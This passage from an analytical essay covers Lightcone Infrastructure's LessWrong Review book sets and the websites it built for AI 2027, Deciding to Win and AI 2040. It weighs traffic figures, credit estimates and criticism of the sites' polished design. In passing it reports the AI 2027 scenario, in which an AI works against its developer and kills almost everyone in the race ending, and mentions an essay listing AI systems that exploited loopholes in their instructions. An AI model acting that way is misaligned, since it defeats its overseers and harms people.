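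The third set, *The Carving of Reality*, came out in August 2023, also for $30. It has 43 essays by 29 authors, again in four volumes. The top post in that year's vote was Catherine Olsson's announcement of microCOVID, a calculator for estimating the risk of catching Covid-19. Raymond Arnold wrote in *Book Launch* (2023) that the logo on the spine of the coordination volume was out of line with the others.

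It was the last set. Four months later, Habryka announced in *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (2023) that there would be no books for 2021 or 2022. Lightcone had sold "many thousands" of copies in all, but each set had taken four to five months of staff time and lost money once he counted that time. Funding had also fallen, and other projects needed the staff.

Readers were baffled that printing existing essays took so long. Pace's team had also expected it to be quick, but it took hundreds of hours three times in a row. Staff had to redraw diagrams, deal with sentences that made sense only with a hyperlink, and recheck about 1,000 pages whenever they changed a margin. They tried hiring someone to make the books, without success.

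One staff member first estimated that another set would cost $20,000 to $40,000, then agreed with a colleague that $200,000 was closer if the disruption to other work was included. At the roughly $230,000 a year that Lightcone's core staff cost by 2025, four to five months would come to between $77,000 and $96,000. If a set sold 3,000 copies, that would add $26 to $32 per copy, roughly doubling the price. One reader said he would happily have paid $50, but not everyone would have, and the team wanted the books to reach people who didn't already use the site.

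### An outside reader's verdict

Sales don't show whether such people got anything out of the books. The best evidence comes from William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who was not a LessWrong regular. He reviewed *A Map That Reflects the Territory* on his blog in September 2021 and revised the review after LessWrong users commented on it.

In *Review of A Map that Reflects the Territory*, Gasarch (2022) graded every essay he read. He rated 15 excellent, 15 good and 15 "meh", and recommended the set. He liked that the essays often raised questions he had never considered, such as why people took so long to invent the wheel. His favourite volume was *Coordination*, where he rated six of ten essays excellent.

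The first of his two main complaints was that the authors wrote for one another, using private vocabulary and leaving out examples. He had to look up or ask about dozens of terms. One essay on prediction markets mentioned a "Hansonian death trap", evidently named after the economist Robin Hanson, so Gasarch emailed Hanson to ask what it meant, but Hanson had never heard of it. LessWrong users explained several other terms. Gasarch collects new words as a hobby and rather enjoyed the search, but most readers would probably have given up.

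His second complaint was about the essays on AI. About a third of the *Alignment* volume discusses Christiano's proposal for training AI systems in stages, and Gasarch wanted the writers to stop debating it and try it. Daniel Kokotajlo and others replied that the AI of the time was not capable enough for a proper test. Gasarch accepted this and added it to his review, but still asked how long people should debate a method they can't yet use. He thought such a debate was worthwhile if it produced interesting results along the way, but he saw none here.

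He differed most from the voters on the *Alignment* volume. He gave only two of its ten essays his top grade, and the two he praises are a list of AI systems that found loopholes in their instructions and a satire by Yudkowsky. He doesn't mention "Embedded Agents", which is in the same volume and won the whole Review. The specialists may have seen merits that he missed, or they may have rewarded a post for its importance to their own research.

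Gasarch's *Review of The Engines of Cognition* (2022) was more favorable. He reported 28 excellent essays, 12 good and 14 "meh". The last figure should be 19, because he describes six "meh" essays in the volume on modularity but counts only one. With that correction, he rated 47% of the essays excellent, against 33% in the first set. He didn't really think the first set was worse, and suspected that he had either marked it too harshly or since been won over by LessWrong. He liked the essays about AI no better than before, but said his own impatience might be to blame.

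Gasarch is only one reader, and he was not fully independent, since Habryka invited him to review the books and Pace proofread his reviews. These connections don't seem to have softened his criticism much. His reviews suggest that the voters chose plenty that an intelligent outsider would enjoy, but that the editors did too little to help outsiders follow it.

### The web page that replaced the books

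Lightcone put its effort into the website instead. In February 2024 it opened a page showing the top 50 posts from each Review (*New LessWrong review winner UI*, 2024). Only a small fraction of the essays' readers had seen the printed books, and the team wanted to give everyone some of the same pleasure. The page groups the posts under six headings, from rationality to technical AI safety, and displays the more accessible subjects most prominently. For logged-in users, a post stays dark until they have read it.

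Every winning post also has its own illustration. The team used the language model GPT-4 to generate three visual metaphors from each essay, then fed them to the image generator Midjourney. Moderators chose from about a dozen results. Many users thought the page was beautiful, but several found the titles hard to read against the pictures. In the discussion under *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* (2024), another user worried that people would start reading posts because of how they looked.

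The team first called the page "The LeastWrong". Users objected that the name implied the winners were the most accurate posts on the site, when nobody had time to check them all properly and voters had also rewarded other qualities. It is now called "Best of LessWrong", which fits the evidence better.

Lightcone also set up prediction markets where people bet on whether a LessWrong post will make the top 50 in its year's Review. The market price serves as an estimate of the probability. A market opens once a post passes 100 karma, and if the estimate rises above 50%, the site displays the post's karma in gold.

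This gives readers an early guess at a verdict that is otherwise at least a year away. But bettors win by predicting what the voters will like, so they lose nothing by sharing the voters' errors. The gold may also make the prediction more likely to come true, because future voters can see which posts other people expect to win.

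## AI 2027 and other websites: evidence from traffic and credit estimates

Lightcone also designs websites that present other groups' forecasts and arguments to the public. The best known is the site for AI 2027, a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI that the AI Futures Project published on 3 April 2025. Millions of people have visited it, compared with the few hundred who vote in the Review. Habryka uses traffic figures and his own estimates of how much credit his team deserves to argue that such projects are worth the money.

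### The page and the people behind it

In the scenario, an American company automates AI research in 2027, finds signs that its AI is working against it, and has to choose between slowing down and staying ahead of China. AI kills almost everyone in 2030 if the company races on, but if the company slows down for a few months, it builds AI that does what people want.

The story is one long page, and as readers scroll, a panel at the top right updates its forecasts to match the date in the text. When the company has to decide, the reader picks a "race" ending or a "slowdown" ending. Links lead to supplements on subjects such as computing power, timelines and the goals an AI might develop. The site also offers the story as a PDF, a recording and a video.

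According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, Habryka, Rafe Kennedy and Raymond Arnold of Lightcone designed and built the site, with some help from Jonas Vollmer, the AI Futures Project's chief operating officer. Lightcone's staff did not write the scenario. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, described who did what in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 episode of the podcast AXRP. He wrote the first draft in early 2024, with a little help from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the overall vision. Thomas Larsen joined them about six months later, and Romeo Dean worked part-time on the computing power and security forecasts. Scott Alexander spent much less time on it than the others, but he rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, and Lifland thinks Alexander probably contributed a great deal to the project's success.

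Writing and design are sometimes hard to separate. The choice of endings, one of the page's most distinctive features, came from the writers. They finished the race ending first, then added a more hopeful one to work out what success would require. They also worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were.

### What the traffic is worth

Habryka reported for Lightcone Infrastructure that AI 2027 had attracted about 5 million users and 10 million page views by December 2025. LessWrong had slightly fewer users that year, 4.2 million, but more than twice as many page views. People had spent 745,423 hours on AI 2027, and the project cost Lightcone and the AI Futures Project roughly $750,000 together, or about a dollar per hour. Lightcone's fee was about $100,000, which didn't cover its salaries.

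Dividing the hours by the users gives an average of nine minutes per user, much less than it takes to read the scenario. Many visitors must have looked at the page and left, while a smaller number read at length. Habryka warns that AI agents have made LessWrong's visitor statistics less reliable. The same may be true of AI 2027's figures, which he doesn't adjust for this.

In one of several attempts to value this attention, he multiplies 10 million page views by $2, about what an online ad click costs for the kind of reader AI 2027 wanted, and gets $20 million. But an advertiser pays once for a click, however many pages the visitor then opens, so counting users instead would halve the figure to $10 million. Either figure represents money saved only if someone would otherwise have bought the clicks, and the AI Futures Project could not have afforded them.

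Habryka also repeats the advertising calculation he made for LessWrong. At the same rate, AI 2027 would have earned $20,000, a thousandth of his other figure. Including the roughly 100 million people who he thinks read or watched something about the scenario elsewhere raises this to only $200,000, well below what the project cost. His two figures for the website differ because attracting a new visitor costs far more than advertisers will pay to reach someone already there, and neither price depends on whether the visitor learned anything.

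Who read the scenario may matter more than how many people did. Habryka says the US vice president and many federal officials and advisers read it. One commenter suggested asking what a political campaign would pay for the vice president to read a document and praise it publicly. That is a better question for a project meant to influence policy, but nobody has a market price for such an endorsement, and an official may read a document without acting on it.

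Habryka even says he would trade everything the Center for Security and Emerging Technology has published for AI 2027's reach. Open Philanthropy gave that think tank around $100 million. Donors can learn from this comparison what Habryka values, but it isn't a measurement. He also acknowledges that the centre's work on the semiconductor supply chain was useful to policymakers.

Habryka's comparison with 80,000 Hours, the careers charity, at least uses a measure that the charity applies to itself, hours of engagement with its material. The charity's latest impact report counted 578,733 hours, and AI 2027's total was 29% higher. 80,000 Hours has a budget of about $15 million a year, so Habryka infers that anyone who thinks the charity is worth its budget should have been willing to spend at least $15 million on AI 2027. Lightcone's 30% share would be $4.5 million, more than twice the $2 million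 it needed from donors for 2026.

But the two totals overlap in subject matter. 80,000 Hours made a popular video about AI 2027, and Habryka says it supplied a large portion of the charity's hours. He takes this as a sign that the charity considers the scenario as valuable as its other material. The large audience may equally be due to the quality of the video, in which case the charity deserves part of the credit for AI 2027's influence. The hours also differ in kind. An hour spent choosing a career may change what someone does for decades, and 80,000 Hours spends part of its budget on advising people individually. Habryka calls the calculation a rough sanity check.

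### Thirty per cent or fifteen

Habryka credits Lightcone with about 30% of AI 2027's impact and the writers with the rest. In a footnote, he says that some of the AI Futures Project's own estimates put Lightcone's share closer to 15%. If the lower figure is right, his comparison with 80,000 Hours would justify $2.25 million, enough to cover Lightcone's needs for about a year.

Any estimate of Lightcone's share of the credit depends on what would have happened without Lightcone. If the same text on a plain page would have had 70% of the effect, then the design added the other 30%, and Lightcone could claim all of that gain. But the design would have been useless without the text, so the writers could reasonably claim half of the gain, leaving Lightcone with 15%. The Shapley value, from game theory, generalizes this rule by averaging what each contributor adds over every order in which the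 contributors could have joined.

| Effect of a plain page, compared with the real site | Lightcone's share if it gets the whole gain | Lightcone's share if it splits the gain equally with the writers |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 15% | 7.5% |
| 70% | 30% | 15% |
| 40% | 60% | 30% |

The two teams may have arrived at 30% and 15% only because they divide joint credit differently, or only because they disagree about how much the design helped. Neither seems to have published its reasoning.

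Traffic figures can't show how much Lightcone's design helped AI 2027, because every visitor saw the site that Lightcone built. At launch, the team could have shown a plain version to a random tenth of visitors and compared how long each group read and how often it shared the link. The copy of the text on LessWrong is little help as a comparison, since Kokotajlo introduced it by urging people to read the website instead.

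As evidence that Lightcone would have been hard to replace, Habryka cites the many other teams that have since asked it for similar sites. These requests show that potential clients admired the work and perhaps thought it explained AI 2027's success, but they were guessing, as was Habryka. Kokotajlo was already known as a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, and Alexander brought a large readership as well as his prose. Most of the 100 million people in Habryka's estimate never saw the panel. The design mattered for them only if it helped attract the journalists and video makers who told them the story.

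### A book, a scorecard and a political report

After AI 2027, Lightcone worked on the launch of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It helped with marketing and built ifanyonebuildsit.com, which answers common objections to the book's argument. It also tried and failed to persuade the publisher to change the cover, which Habryka thought was horrible. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller. When pressed for a number, Habryka said he would give Lightcone about 7% of the credit for the book's impact and MIRI the rest. He considers this project less important than AI 2027 but closer to the message he wants people to hear.

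Lightcone also designed the site for AI Lab Watch, which scores AI companies on their safety practices. No traffic figures or credit estimates for the site appear to be public.

Lightcone built the site for Deciding to Win in a week, working through about three nights. Simon Bazelon, Lauren Harper Pope and Liam Kerr published the report on 27 October 2025. It urges Democratic candidates to pay more attention to what voters want and take more moderate positions on many issues. Posts about it received millions of views, and most major American newspapers covered it. Habryka thinks the three would otherwise have put a PDF on a web page that would have been miserable to read on a phone. He estimates that his team increased the report's impact by 60–70%, and that the team "naively" deserves about 35% of the credit.

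Those figures nearly agree. If the report would have had an impact of 100 without Lightcone, it had 160 to 170 with it, so Lightcone contributed 60 to 70, or 38–41% of the total. This calculation credits the whole gain to Lightcone. Splitting the gain equally with the authors would reduce Lightcone's share to 19–21%.

If Habryka used the same method for AI 2027, his 30% estimate means the design increased that project's impact by about 43%, less than his team achieved in a week for Deciding to Win. The larger gain for Deciding to Win is possible, because a badly displayed PDF is easy to improve on. But political reporters are used to reading PDFs, and many of them would probably have covered a report about the future of the Democratic Party whatever it looked like. A 60–70% gain is more believable among people who followed a link on their phones than among the press.

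The AI 2027 team asked Habryka to include a disclaimer in his fundraising post. They said they had hired Lightcone only because it was best placed to build an excellent site quickly, and that this implied no support for its other activities or its philosophical views. The donor who declined to repeat a $100,000 gift pointed out that the website thanks many people but doesn't mention Lightcone. The donor thought Lightcone was in a fragile position as such a powerful helper to a coalition that would rather not name it. A contractor can accept that, but Lightcone's donors are paying for influence, and a client that distances itself from Lightcone is unlikely to listen to it about AI.

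### AI 2040

The same donor also had doubts about AI 2027. The donor argued that AI companies will get the world's attention anyway, so people worried about AI should concentrate on deciding what to say once the world is paying attention. The sequel, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, comes closer to doing that. The team launched it on 9 July 2026. It describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, which the launch post calls a recommendation rather than a prediction.

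Lightcone almost certainly built much of the site. Its donation page had said it was working on the sequel, and at the launch a Lightcone staff member wrote on LessWrong that they had spent many months on the project and that others, chiefly Arnold, had spent even longer. The staff member didn't say who had done what. They also wrote that they had seen better plans than AI 2040, but none written up in such detail. Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that he had contributed less writing this time, and the team didn't list him as an author.

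The front page of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* links to more than a dozen supplements, including a tool for exploring economic growth. The launch post recommends using a computer because the site works much less well on a phone. This is awkward for Lightcone, which presented being easy to read on a phone as one of the main selling points of *Deciding to Win*. No figures for *AI 2040*'s traffic, cost or division of credit seem to be public yet, so it is unclear whether it has matched *AI 2027*. Lightcone's other large launch in 2026 was Lightcone Commons, its grant-making platform.

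### Does the polish mislead?

*How AI microsites reshape persuasion, urgency, and memory* (2025), an essay published less than four weeks after AI 2027, described elegant single-purpose websites about AI as a new genre that mixes research with activism. Its author worries that the sites' polish quietly affects what readers consider probable or inevitable. A commenter on Lightcone's 2026 appeal made a similar complaint, comparing Lightcone's design work to printing a report on glossy paper in vivid colour, and wondered whether AI 2027's panel had helped people think or had mainly made the page look professional and trustworthy.

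Lifland's account gives some support to this worry. For computing power, the team more or less built a model first and based the story on its numbers. But it wrote its supplements on timelines and the speed of progress later, mostly to explain its reasoning. Someone watching the numbers change beside the text could easily suppose that the whole story came from a model. Moving the main events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant rewriting much of the story, so the team changed little. Lifland also says the particular goals the scenario gives its AIs had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. The writers picked them because the AIs in the story had to have some goals.

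The name has also caused problems. When the team began writing, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could do everything people can, so he thought it was as likely to arrive before then as after. By publication, his median had moved later, though he still considered 2027 the single most likely year. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note explaining this near the top of *AI 2027*, but people who had only heard the name would not have seen it.

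Habryka, who heads the organisation that designed the site, has sharper criticisms of the scenario than most outsiders. In December 2025 he wrote that its timelines were too short. He called its picture of the alignment problem "hilariously over-optimistic", because in the slowdown ending people suddenly get a superintelligence that does what they want, with little explanation of how. He also thinks some of the forecasting rests on confused models that have become too complicated for their own authors to understand. Those models help make the site look rigorous, so readers may trust some of its numbers more than he thinks they should.

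He is still glad to have worked on it, because he expects the future to look more like AI 2027 than like any other story he has read. His criticism of the timelines may soon be out of date. Alexander wrote in July 2026 that the scenario had correctly predicted the rapid spread of coding agents early that year, though as a co-author he isn't a neutral judge. That month a member of the AI Futures Project gave a median estimate of 2028 or 2029, one or two years later than the title's date.

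Defenders of the format have separate arguments for the writing and for the polish. Larsen defends the writing in *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), a post on what researchers should do next. He says most proposals for managing advanced AI are abstract enough to fit many possible futures, so the people who write them can overlook contradictions that would appear if they told the story step by step. Lifland gives the example of a slowdown ending in which people had years to make AI safe. The team worked on it for some time but couldn't make the international politics believable. In the ending they published, people have a few months and get lucky. The team learned something useful from this, but they would have learned it from writing a plain document too.

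One commenter on Lightcone's appeal offered a different defence of the polish, arguing that many powerful people form their opinions from television, short videos and conversation, and that some subjects are too complicated for any of these. An attractive page that gets such people to read several thousand words is useful even if its content is flawed. Another reader doubted that AI 2040 would have this effect, arguing that politicians neither know nor care about some of the ideas in it.

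Publishing a scenario in detail also gives critics something definite to attack. The AI Futures Project encourages this by offering $100 to anyone who finds an error in AI 2027 and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot 2026), George Hotz, who founded a company that makes driver-assistance hardware, criticises a picture of a data centre in the ocean. He says anyone can generate a picture, but building real hardware means dealing with suppliers who send the wrong part, chips that warp in the oven and, in this case, barnacles. He believes that scenarios of this kind greatly underestimate such delays. He could be this specific because the site showed a particular machine in a particular place, though the same picture may make the plan more believable to readers who have never built hardware.
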